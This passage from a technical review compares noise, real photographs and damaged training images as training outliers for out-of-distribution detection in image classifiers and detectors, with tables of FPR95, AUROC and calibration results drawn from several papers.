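| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 → 0.551 | 0.719 → 0.717 |
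| SVHN | LSUN classrooms | 0.722 → 0.364 | 0.717 → 0.710 |
| MNIST | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 0.492 → 0.105 | 0.464 → 0.191 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.654 → 0.373 | 0.663 → 0.529 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.821 → 0.787 | 0.820 → 0.818 |

The MNIST results follow the same order as before, with smaller reductions in confidence. The large fall on house numbers did not recur. The CIFAR-10 result is the most informative because that network's mean confidence on noise made from permuted photographs was 0.104, close to the minimum. Low confidence on noise is therefore not enough to produce low confidence on house numbers.

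A cut-off on fine detail could explain both outcomes. In the invented example above, cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7 both separate noise from CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly, but the one at 0.3 leaves house numbers on the same side as the photographs. Both give the same outlier loss, so chance or small differences in training may decide where the cut-off ends up. The training noise may also have differed. Tang and colleagues describe CEDA's outliers only as random noise and permuted images, and do not mention blurring. Their CIFAR-10 network still had a confidence of 0.732 on uniform noise, which would be surprising if raw noise had been among its outliers.

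Their other two colour networks are weaker evidence against carry-over, because CEDA barely lowered confidence even on permuted noise, to 0.579 for CIFAR-100 and 0.689 for SVHN. If training hasn't made a network less confident on noise, its high confidence on photographs is little evidence about whether low confidence on noise would carry over to them. In the same comparison, ACET lowered the CIFAR-100 network's confidence on noise to 0.193. The original pattern then recurred, with confidence falling from 0.612 to 0.395 on house numbers but rising slightly on CIFAR-10 photographs and classrooms. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, however, ACET reduced confidence on house numbers only to 0.707.

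The SVHN-trained network of Kristiadi and colleagues gives some support to the original results for that set. With noise training, its average FPR95 over six test sets fell from 22.4% to 11.4%. The average over the four real sets must have fallen from 21.8% to at most 17.1%, the value it would have if FPR95 on the two synthetic sets had dropped to zero. So here, unlike for CIFAR-10, noise training certainly helped with real images.

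Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, tested a version of ACET that started from raw uniform noise instead of smooth noise. They report AUROC for each test set:

| Test images | CIFAR-10 network, ordinary | CIFAR-10 network, noise outliers | CIFAR-100 network, ordinary | CIFAR-100 network, noise outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.958 | 0.828 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
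| The other CIFAR set | 0.873 | 0.853 | 0.786 | 0.770 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.919 | 0.885 | 0.810 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet | 0.875 | 0.848 | 0.808 | 0.794 |
| Smooth noise | 0.965 | 0.912 | 0.734 | 0.663 |
| Uniform noise | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |

Both networks separated uniform noise perfectly from familiar photographs, but they became worse at recognising the other images in the table as unfamiliar, except for house numbers. On those, one network improved and the other got worse. Part of the decline may be due to the networks becoming weaker classifiers, since test error rose from 5.6% to 7.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 26.2% on CIFAR-100.

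In the CIFAR-10 column, AUROC fell on both smooth noise and house numbers. This fits the explanation based on fine detail, since training on raw noise does not teach a network to be less confident on smoother images. In the CIFAR-100 column, AUROC fell on smooth noise but rose on house numbers, which a cut-off on detail alone cannot explain.

The ordinary networks also differed widely on house numbers (SVHN). Meinke and Hein's CIFAR-10 network, which had never trained on outliers, reached an AUROC of 0.958. The older ordinary network of Hein and colleagues reached 0.850, and their CEDA network reached 0.978. Meinke and Hein's network also had a lower test error than the older ordinary network, 5.6% compared with 8.87%. A different architecture and training setup therefore gave most of CEDA's improvement on house numbers without any noise.

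## Noise compared with real photographs as training outliers

The main alternative to noise is a large collection of real photographs. Few researchers have compared the two on the same network, and photographs usually worked better in the comparisons below. How much better depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the test includes.

### The same network with both kinds of outlier

Kristiadi and colleagues used LeNet for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a larger residual network for the colour datasets. Each training step combined 128 familiar images with 128 outliers, which were smooth noise made from permuted training images in one version and ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels in the other.

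For CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 52.4% without outliers, 31.0% with noise and 22.8% with photographs. For CIFAR-100, it was 81.0%, 60.1% and 54.0%, and for SVHN, 22.4%, 11.4% and 2.1%. Noise gave 72% of the improvement that photographs gave for CIFAR-10, 77% for CIFAR-100 and 54% for SVHN.

Because two of the six test sets are synthetic, the separate results are more informative. For CIFAR-10, they are:

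| Test images | No outliers | Smooth noise as outliers | Photographs as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 34.5% | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, three colour channels | 42.4% | 44.9% | 26.8% |
| LSUN classrooms | 53.3% | 49.0% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| Uniform noise | 87.7% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| Smooth noise | 35.1% | about 0% | 14.2% |

Kristiadi and colleagues do not list the result on smooth noise after training on smooth noise, but their average of 31.0% is possible only if that result was about zero.

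Noise was slightly better than photographs on house numbers. The large improvement there agrees with Hein and colleagues but not with Tang and colleagues. House numbers account for 85% of the improvement from noise across the four real test sets. Without them, noise lowered average FPR95 only from 52.3% to 50.7%, while photographs lowered it to 37.5%. Neither kind of outlier helped much on CIFAR-100, the test set most similar to the training images.

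The next table leaves out the synthetic test sets for all five training sets. The last column shows the improvement from noise divided by the improvement from photographs.

| Training images | No outliers | Smooth noise | Photographs | Noise's share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 77.0% | 40.1% | 24.2% | 70% |
| MNIST | 15.5% | 11.3% | 8.1% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.9% | 39.9% | 30.7% | 47% |
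| SVHN | 21.8% | 17.1% | 0.1% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.9% | 75.7% | 68.2% | 2% |

Noise was a reasonable substitute for photographs with the greyscale datasets but almost useless with CIFAR-100, where nearly all of the reduction in FPR95 from 81.0% to 60.1% came from the two noise tests. For Fashion-MNIST, more than half of the improvement came from the test on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, where FPR95 fell from 87.2% to 0.5%. Noise also helped on handwritten letters, reducing FPR95 from 73.6% to 50.2%.

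Small differences in these tables mean little. Kristiadi and colleagues averaged over five prediction runs, but the spread for these networks is zero, so they evidently repeated only the predictions, not the training. Retraining the networks might reverse a difference as small as that between 58.2% and 57.8%.

The results on uniform noise test whether training on one kind of noise helps networks detect another. FPR95 fell from 87.7% to 26.7% for CIFAR-10, from 97.6% to 73.3% for CIFAR-100 and from 30.0% to zero for SVHN. Networks that had only learned to flag images lacking fine detail would not have improved, so these networks must have learned something that applies to both kinds of noise, though not reliably.

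Training with photographs as outliers removed all errors on uniform noise for these three training sets, but worked less well on smooth noise, where FPR95 was still 65.2% for the network trained on CIFAR-100. Using photographs and smooth noise together might therefore cover more kinds of image than either alone, but Kristiadi and colleagues do not report a network trained on both.

### Calibration and Bayesian networks

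A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For CIFAR-10, this error was 10.0% without outliers, 11.5% with noise and 13.2% with photographs. For CIFAR-100, it was 14.3% without outliers, 16.1% with noise and 15.0% with photographs. For SVHN, noise made no difference. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on any of the three datasets.

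The calibration error of 10.0% reported for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is higher than the usual definition allows. That definition sorts predictions into ranges of confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, and weights it by the number of images. The network had a mean confidence of 96.7% and an accuracy of 94.8%. Ranges where accuracy exceeds confidence can contribute at most 3.3 points to the error, because mean confidence is only 3.3 points below 100%. Ranges where confidence exceeds accuracy must contribute 1.9 points more than those do, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so at most 5.2. The total therefore cannot exceed 8.5%. Kristiadi and colleagues may have averaged over the ranges without weighting them. In that case, a few images in a sparse range could have a large effect, and the rise from 10.0% to 11.5% is only weak evidence that noise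 harms calibration.

The result also depends on whether the test includes unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested calibration on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and counted every answer on an unfamiliar image as wrong. Training with photographs as outliers reduced a related measure of calibration error from 19.4% to 9.3% for CIFAR-10. A small loss of calibration on familiar images may be worth accepting if the classifier will often meet unfamiliar ones.

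For Bayesian networks, their main subject, Kristiadi and colleagues approximated the average over many sets of weights in two ways. The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the weights that ordinary training finds, while variational Bayes learns a distribution during training, in this case only for the last layer. They then added outliers in four ways:

- An extra "none" class contains all the outliers.
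- Soft labels treat every label as a list of probabilities, which for outliers is uniform.
- Mixed labels use probabilities for outliers and ordinary labels for familiar images.
- The usual outlier loss gets a probabilistic interpretation.

For the last method, they enter each outlier $z$ into the training data $K$ times, once with each class label. The ordinary cross-entropy over these copies is

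$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z) = K\,L_{\text{out}}(z),$$

where $L_{\text{out}}$ is the cross-entropy to uniform. Teaching a network every possible answer for an image therefore has the same effect as teaching it to be unsure, apart from a constant factor.

The table shows what these changes did for CIFAR-10. All rows with outliers use smooth noise.

| Network | FPR95, all six test sets | FPR95, real images | FPR95, uniform noise | Calibration error |
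|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no outliers | 52.4% | 47.9% | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary, usual outlier loss | 31.0% | 39.9% | 26.7% | 11.5% |
| Laplace, no outliers | 53.6% | 48.5% | 92.8% | 7.5% |
| Laplace, "none" class | 26.4% | 38.8% | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 28.4% | 39.5% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Laplace, usual outlier loss | 35.3% | 40.5% | 49.8% | 7.2% |
| Laplace, soft labels | 37.9% | 52.4% | 17.7% | 16.0% |
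| Ensemble of five, no outliers | 32.3% | 40.3% | 0.0% | 4.5% |

The Laplace approximation mostly improved calibration. It made little difference to detection on real images, where three of the four methods gave almost the same result as an ordinary network trained with noise. Most of the apparent differences between those methods come from uniform noise.

Soft labels gave worse results on real images, and some networks trained with them failed completely. With noise as outliers, a Laplace network for SVHN classified only 18.8% of the digits correctly, and a variational network for CIFAR-100 classified only 1.0% of the images correctly, which is chance level.

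The variational Bayes results also show that training on one kind of noise may not help with another. The CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 on uniform noise was 13.8% without outliers, but 100.0% after training on smooth noise with either the usual outlier loss or a "none" class. The same outliers greatly helped the ordinary network on uniform noise.

Averaging the predictions of five networks trained without outliers (last row of the table) worked about as well on real images as training one network with noise. The ensemble did better for CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 on real images of 71.2% compared with 75.7% for noise, and for SVHN, with 11.7% compared with 17.1%. An ensemble takes five times as much computation to train and run, so noise is still attractive where computing power is limited. Adding a "none" class trained on photographs improved even the ensemble, reducing its average FPR95 over all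 test sets from 32.3% to 17.0% for CIFAR-10.

### A network with very few training images

*Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared more sources of outliers in the unusual setting of dataset distillation, which condenses a large training set into a few synthetic images. These images are optimised so that a network trained on them performs as much as possible like one trained on the full set. The comparison used ten condensed images per class.

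| Outliers | AUROC | Share of the improvement from varied photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.634 | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.668 | 51% |
| Uniform noise | 0.667 | 50% |
| SVHN | 0.663 | 44% |
| 300,000 varied photographs | 0.701 | 100% |

The training set was almost certainly CIFAR-10, although the table in the paper does not list it. In other experiments with ten images per class, Ma and colleagues report an AUROC without outliers of 0.641 for CIFAR-10 and 0.585 for CIFAR-100. If the training set was CIFAR-10, the test images were textures and four collections of photographs of objects and scenes, with no noise among them, so noise outliers did help with real images here.

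Ma and colleagues call the improvement from noise or from a single dataset "very subtle". That is fair in absolute terms, since an AUROC of 0.668 is still poor. But noise produced half the improvement that 300,000 photographs did, so "very subtle" understates its value as an alternative that requires no photographs.

Photographs of house numbers (SVHN) were no better than noise. They have edges, shading and natural colours, but they all show much the same thing. The small differences between SVHN and the two kinds of noise are not meaningful, because the results for no outliers and for varied photographs each differ by about 0.01 between two tables in the paper.

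These results may not apply to ordinary training. When trained on a hundred condensed images, the network classified only about 52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With the full training set, accuracy was 85.7%, and using photographs as outliers raised AUROC from 0.800 to 0.932, roughly twice the improvement with condensed images. Ma and colleagues do not report results for noise outliers with the full training set. Their method also condenses the outliers by optimising them together with the training images, so the network may not have trained on plain noise.

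### The importance of variety

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for using photographs as training outliers. The table gives FPR95 before and after fine-tuning, with OOD images as the positive class. The last column excludes Gaussian noise, two-valued noise and blobs.

| Classifier's training images | All test sets | Without noise and blobs |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% → 0.1% | 7.2% → 0.2% |
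| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% → 9.5% | 40.3% → 14.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% → 38.5% | 70.0% → 53.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% → 14.0% | 65.3% → 3.5% |
| Places365 | 63.5% → 28.2% | 67.3% → 40.5% |

The improvements are large even without the synthetic test sets. The training outliers also did not have to resemble the test images. After training with photographs of ordinary scenes and objects as outliers, the SVHN classifier detected emojis and photographed letters much better.

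Hendrycks and colleagues tested what makes a good outlier set by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier photographs from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured OOD detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is high when a detector finds most OOD images with few false alarms.

| Outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
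| 10 classes from CIFAR-100 | 78.5% |
| 30 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 classes | 85.3% |
| Varied photographs from the web | 90.5% |

Thirty classes were clearly better than ten, but further classes added almost nothing. The number of images rises with the number of classes, so this experiment alone does not separate variety from quantity. Quantity seems to matter less, however. In another test, 50,000 photographs from the web worked almost as well as the far larger collection. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images but only ten classes, and performance hardly improved when Hendrycks and colleagues used all of it as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

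Together with the SVHN result of Ma and colleagues, this suggests that variety matters more than realism alone. A network can recognise outliers by their digits if they all show digits, but no single feature identifies outliers that show thousands of different things. The network then does better to learn what the familiar classes look like. Noise varies from pixel to pixel, but a network can identify nearly all of it from a few simple statistics.

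Generated images near the boundary of the training data are not a full substitute for real photographs either. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The GAN learned to produce images close to the familiar classes, and the classifier was trained to be unsure about them. Hendrycks and colleagues ran that team's code on CIFAR-10 with one fixed setting for all test sets. FPR95 rose from 32.3% for the ordinary classifier to 37.3% after training with the GAN, then fell to 11.8% when they fine-tuned the GAN-trained classifier with photographs. The GAN raised AUROC slightly, from 0.881 to 0.896, but fine-tuning with photographs raised it to 0.972.

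### Where photographs fail as outliers

Photographs used as outliers help little when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones more than they resemble the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a classifier of 365 types of scene on photographs of 69 other types. Fine-tuning with outliers left FPR95 practically unchanged, at 87.3% before and 87.5% after. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. Noise has the same weakness, so photographs have their main advantage over noise on images that differ moderately from the familiar ones, such as classrooms for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

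Training with photographs as outliers can also fail to improve detection much on images that look very different from photographs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with small photographs derived from ImageNet as outliers. Detection improved on most of the test sets with unfamiliar classes, but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look so unlike photographs. When Ma and colleagues used 300,000 photographs as outliers with condensed CIFAR-10 images, AUROC on Gaussian noise rose only from 0.838 to 0.854.

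Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows the effect of training on a very narrow set of outliers. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This network had a separate class for outliers instead of a uniform target, but the problem is similar because training on a few kinds of outliers gives little indication of how the network will treat others.

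Using photographs as outliers can also make the classifier worse at its main task. Li and colleagues found that outlier training lowered accuracy on familiar images, and lowered it by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes. A network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of photographs may become less able to recognise a known object in an unusual form.

Other researchers did not find the same loss on unaltered images. Kristiadi and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 accuracy of 94.8% without outliers and 94.6% with photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced the error rate from 5.16% to 4.26% by training with outliers from the start, although fine-tuning an existing network with them increased it slightly, to 5.27%. The harm therefore seems to depend on the outliers and the training procedure. None of these papers reports how noise outliers affect accuracy on altered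 images of familiar classes. Noise might do less harm than photographs because it resembles those images less, but that needs testing.

### Full-size images and pretrained networks

Both direct comparisons of noise and photographs used images of 32 × 32 pixels or less. No published comparison seems to use full-size photographs, vision transformers or pretrained classifiers, so the evidence at larger scale concerns only realistic outliers.

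Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 scene classifier, already trained on large photographs from Places365, with outliers from about 21,000 ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning reduced FPR95 from 84.1% to 49.9% on textures and from 86.3% to 65.3% on photographs of ImageNet objects. Outlier training with photographs therefore works on larger images and with an existing network, but many errors remain.

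Ma and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels. With the full training sets, photographs raised AUROC from 0.829 to 0.845, from 0.677 to 0.690 and from 0.832 to 0.839. Image size may partly explain this. The 300,000 photographs are 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarging them to 128 × 128 makes them blurry. The network could then identify outliers by their blur rather than their content, as it can with smooth noise.

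Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, object detection, in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. A detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it, and normally treats anything outside its list of classes as background. They used an image generator to insert unusual objects, such as animals and household items, into street scenes. They then fine-tuned pretrained detectors, some of them based on vision transformers, with an extra class for these objects.

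Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many false alarms it raises, and a perfect score is 100%. The detector with the largest transformer scored 87.5% on a test set of isolated road obstacles but 32.1% on a set of varied pictures from the web, when only boxes that fit the real object reasonably well counted as correct. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the first set closely matches their inserted objects. The second has different viewpoints and dense groups, such as flocks of sheep, while the training pictures contained at most three inserted objects each.

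They also found that accurate boxes and labels for the outliers mattered more than the number of outliers or their content. This qualifies the case for variety, at least for object detectors, which must learn where an object is as well as whether it is unfamiliar. The finding may not apply to image classifiers, which don't need boxes.

Noise outliers may do no better on full-size images than on small ones. A 224 × 224 image has about 50 times as many pairs of neighbouring pixels as a 32 × 32 image, so in uniform noise the average squared difference between neighbours varies about seven times less from image to image. This makes uniform noise even easier to recognise, and the outlier loss could reach its minimum even sooner. A pretrained network also starts with features that respond to many objects and textures, so it may need very little further training to separate noise from photographs.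 However, these richer features might help low confidence carry over from noise to unfamiliar objects. A small experiment could settle this by fine-tuning one pretrained network with noise and another with photographs, then testing both on the same unfamiliar images.

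## Outliers made by damaging the training images

Outliers can also be made from the training images. If a program destroys the object in a photograph but leaves most of the rest alone, the result keeps roughly the colours, contrast and fine detail of a real photograph, so a network can't rely on the cues that distinguish ordinary noise from photographs. Nobody has to collect extra pictures, either. The aim is to imitate what *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calls "near OoD" images, which look like the training images but show something else.

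### Why outliers should be close to the training data

Lee and colleagues argued for such outliers in 2017 with an example using points in a plane. They trained a network to separate two clusters, one for each class, and to have low confidence on outlier points. When the outliers came from a large square, few landed near the clusters, and the network stayed confident well outside the classes. When the same number came from a smaller square around the clusters, the network was confident only on the classes. Its confidence was also low farther out, where it had no training outliers.

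In a plane, shrinking the sides of the square to 40% makes the same number of points about six times as dense. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, shrinking each range to 40% would multiply the density by about $10^{1222}$, but the smaller box would still contain almost nothing except low-contrast noise. Outliers close to photographs have to be made from photographs or by a generator trained to imitate them. Lee and colleagues used a generator, but damaging the training images takes less computation.

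Hafner and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to networks that predict a number with a margin of uncertainty. Their method, noise contrastive priors, adds noise to training inputs and trains the network to give a wide margin for these noisy inputs. They also hoped that uncertainty learned just outside the data would extend further out.

### Noise added to photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier using noise-distorted images as outliers. It learned only to recognise the distortion and did not get better at detecting new OOD images. The paper gives no numerical results for this experiment and does not report the type or strength of the noise, so it is unclear how widely the result applies.

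Wilson, Dayoub and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Inliers Make Great Outliers*, had much more success with object detectors. They left a trained detector unchanged and added a small monitoring network. For each object, the monitor receives 28,879 numbers, which summarise the outputs of all 64 convolutional layers inside the object's box. It learns to tell clean objects from the same objects with noise added to either the whole image or only the box.

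The next table gives FPR95, with familiar objects as the positive class. PASCAL-VOC contains everyday objects and BDD100K contains driving scenes. The VOS method retrains the detector with artificial outliers in its feature space.

| Familiar / unfamiliar objects | Best earlier method without retraining | VOS | Monitor, noise in box | Monitor, noise in whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC / MS-COCO | 56.9% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 51.4% |
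| PASCAL-VOC / OpenImages | 58.7% | 51.3% | 30.6% | 27.5% |
| BDD100K / MS-COCO | 57.7% | 44.3% | 58.2% | 44.6% |
| BDD100K / OpenImages | 55.0% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 23.3% |

The monitor was far ahead on OpenImages but not on MS-COCO. For PASCAL-VOC against MS-COCO, its AUROC was 0.829 with noise in the box and 0.779 with noise in the whole image. Plain confidence scored higher, at 0.835.

Noise strength may partly explain why Wilson and colleagues succeeded where Hendrycks and colleagues failed. For PASCAL-VOC, Wilson and colleagues shifted each pixel value by a random amount of up to 25. They don't state the range of values, but if it was 0 to 255, as is usual for their software, this is about a tenth of the range. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, such noise raises the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels by only 0.006, compared with a value of 0.167 for pure uniform noise.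 This average varies by more than 0.006 between photographs, so it can't identify the noisy ones by itself. Detection was poor with very weak noise, improved as the noise got stronger and then declined, but it became as bad as VOS only when the maximum shift reached 75 to 100. Wilson and colleagues measured this on the OpenImages test objects, so the choice of strength may have made those results slightly too good.

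The task and the trained part also differed. A classifier that trains on noisy images can develop a new feature for noise, while a monitor on a fixed detector can use only the features that already exist. This can't be the whole explanation, because the monitor also receives the outputs of the earliest layers, which respond directly to fine detail and should make noise easy to recognise. The monitor still learned something useful about unfamiliar objects.

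Wilson and colleagues also compared other kinds of damage. On OpenImages, the monitor's AUROC was 0.882 when they filled the box with noise, 0.852 when they shuffled its pixels and 0.442 when they painted it black. They suggest that shuffling destroys low-level features that real unfamiliar objects would still have. They also warn that noise from a poor camera could make the monitor flag familiar objects.

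### Jigsaws, inverted colours, mosaics and speckle

Ma and colleagues damage photographs in four ways and apply one of them to each image:

- Jigsaw cuts the image into six to eight patches and shuffles them.
- Inversion replaces every value $x$ in some of the colour channels by $1-x$.
- Mosaic blurs the image until it is unrecognisable.
- Speckle replaces each value $x$ by $x + xu$, where $u$ is random between 0 and 1, and clips the result at 1.

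Jigsaw keeps the colours and most of the texture but breaks up the object. Inversion keeps every edge in place, so a frog with inverted red is still recognisable as a frog. Speckle adds noise in proportion to brightness and brightens the picture, raising a value of 0.5 to 0.75 on average.

Ma and colleagues tested each kind separately, with a classifier trained on ten condensed images per CIFAR-10 class:

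| Outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.641 |
| Mosaic | 0.647 |
| Inversion | 0.665 |
| Jigsaw | 0.693 |
| Speckle | 0.707 |
| All four kinds | 0.725 |
| 300,000 varied photographs | 0.713 |

Mosaic was almost useless, as one would expect if the network detects blur regardless of the image's content. Speckle did best of the four, although it is a form of noise. The mixture did better than speckle and slightly better than the real photographs, which supports using varied outliers.

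The method also worked with the full training sets. The test images here were all real, with no noise among them.

| Training set | No outliers | Photographs | Damaged training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.932 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.821 |
| ImageNette | 0.829 | 0.845 | 0.880 |
| ImageFruit | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.749 |
| ImageMisc | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.847 |

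Damaged training images worked better as outliers than photographs in four of the six rows. The last three rows are ImageNet subsets, for which the outlier photographs were enlarged and probably blurry. Damaged training images already have the right size and sharpness. Photographs were slightly better on SVHN, and Ma and colleagues point out that damaged digits cover a much narrower range of content than photographs do.

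Accuracy on familiar images did not suffer. For CIFAR-100, it was 57.5% without outliers and 58.6% with damaged images.

### Shuffling the pixels that matter most

Ma and colleagues damage the whole picture, including the background. Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, instead uses the network to find the object. At each training step, the program computes the derivative $G$ of the correct class's logit with respect to every pixel value. A large derivative means that a small change to that pixel value would strongly affect the logit.

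The program then adds up $\exp(G)$ over the three colour channels of each pixel, picks the pixels with the highest totals and shuffles them among themselves. With a share of 10%, it shuffles about 102 of the 1,024 pixels in a small image. Because $\exp(G)$ is larger for positive $G$ than for negative $G$, the method favours pixels that would raise the logit if they became brighter and ranks last those that would raise it equally strongly by becoming darker.

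Another version adds the derivatives to the image instead of shuffling pixels:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{top}}$$

Here $G_{\text{top}}$ keeps only the derivatives with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. For small $\alpha$, adding $\alpha G_{\text{top}}$ to the image raises the logit by about $\alpha\lVert G_{\text{top}}\rVert^2$. A large $\alpha$ also destroys the object, so the outlier contains no recognisable bird or car, but the network may still classify it with high confidence. ACET searches for confident images in a similar way, but starts from noise.

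Regmi defines the outlier loss as the divergence from the prediction to the uniform distribution, but gives its derivative as $p_k - 1/K$, which is the derivative of the divergence in the opposite direction. The difference matters most for outliers designed to be convincing. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.999, the derivative with respect to the leading logit is 0.899 under the paper's formula, but about 0.009 for the loss as defined.

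On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 over five test sets fell from 57.5% to 29.9%. Regmi describes FPR95 as the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. A network trained with photographs from Tiny ImageNet as outliers reached 46.8%. Part of the improvement comes from a change of score, because the 57.5% was measured with confidence and the 29.9% with SCALE, which adjusts the network's features before computing a score. With SCALE, the ordinary network reached 53.2%. The table, from the supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, shows the separate results.

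| Test images | Ordinary, confidence | Photographs as outliers | Shuffled pixels, confidence | Shuffled pixels, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 57.2% | 20.2% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| SVHN | 59.1% | 40.8% | 39.3% | 33.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 52.6% | 50.9% | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| Textures | 61.9% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 53.1% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 56.6% | 66.1% | 53.6% | 54.3% |
| Average | 57.5% | 46.8% | 33.1% | 29.9% |

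MNIST and iSUN account for three-quarters of the improvement in confidence. Both iSUN and Places365 contain photographs of scenes, yet FPR95 fell to 4.3% on iSUN and only to 53.6% on Places365, so the content can't explain the difference. A likely cause is the way the photographs were shrunk, because shrinking without enough smoothing leaves rough, irregular pixels, a little like shuffled ones.

Ma and colleagues' results have the same pattern. With condensed CIFAR-100 images, damaged outliers lowered FPR95 from 91.7% to 68.9% on iSUN but only from 91.9% to 89.0% on Places365. Shrinking the iSUN and Places365 images by the same method and retesting would settle the question.

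For CIFAR-10, Regmi shuffled a random 20% of the pixels, without using the derivatives. Training with these images as outliers gave an average FPR95 of 7.7%, compared with 19.5% for photographs. The shuffled images did better overall only because of their results on MNIST and iSUN. Photographs did better on SVHN, textures and Places365, averaging 8.8% against 12.0%.

### How much is due to the outliers

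Regmi changed the network as well as the outliers. Before the last layer computes the logits, the method standardises the image's $m$ features $h_1,\dots,h_m$. It subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $s_h$ and multiplies by a constant $s$. The squared length of the new feature vector is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{s_h}\,s\right)^2 = \frac{s^2}{s_h^2}\,(m-1)\,s_h^2 = s^2(m-1),$$

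which is the same for every image. The network can therefore no longer become more confident simply by making its features larger. Dividing the features by their length has a similar purpose but worked less well, with an FPR95 of 40.8% on CIFAR-100 instead of 29.9%.

Regmi reports no network with standardised features and no outliers, which would separate the two effects. The experiments with different kinds of damage help, because they all use standardised features:

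| Damage | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, strength 10 | 13.9% | 53.8% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.1 | 8.6% | 43.8% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.01 | 8.7% | 42.6% |
| Derivatives added, best strength | 9.3% | 39.2% |
| All pixels shuffled | 10.0% | 36.6% |
| Random 10% shuffled | 8.7% | 34.2% |
| Most important 10% shuffled | 8.1% | 29.9% |
| Random 20% shuffled | 7.7% | 34.2% |
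| Most important 20% shuffled | 8.7% | 35.4% |

Noise of strength 10 leaves almost nothing of the photograph, so the first row is close to training on pure noise. On CIFAR-100, its 53.8% is no better than the 53.2% the ordinary network gets with the same scoring method, so standardised features probably contribute little there without good outliers. On CIFAR-10, the first row is far below the 29.9% the ordinary network gets when confidence is the score. LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logits during training and uses no outliers, gives almost the same figures as the first row, 14.0% on CIFAR-10 and 52.4% on CIFAR-100. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from normalisation.

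Choosing the important pixels helped less than the headline result suggests. Shuffling every pixel (ordinary pixel permutation) already brought CIFAR-100 down to 36.6%. Selecting the most important 10% was about four percentage points better than selecting a random 10%, but the advantage disappeared at 20%.

The results with milder noise also limit what one can conclude from Hendrycks and colleagues' failure. In these tests the whole classifier trained on noisy photographs, and detection improved on both datasets. The standardised features or the different score may explain the better result on CIFAR-10, but they can't easily explain the gap between weak and strong noise on CIFAR-100.

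### Test images that closely resemble the training images

The CIFAR-10 classifier did well on images for which noise outliers had made little difference in earlier experiments. With confidence as the score, training on outliers made by shuffling a random 20% of pixels lowered FPR95 from 53.1% to 31.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 43.3% to 20.8% on Tiny ImageNet. But LogitNorm reached 34.4% and 24.3% without any outliers, so the shuffled images may account for only about three percentage points of the improvement. Regmi gives no such results for the CIFAR-100 classifier.

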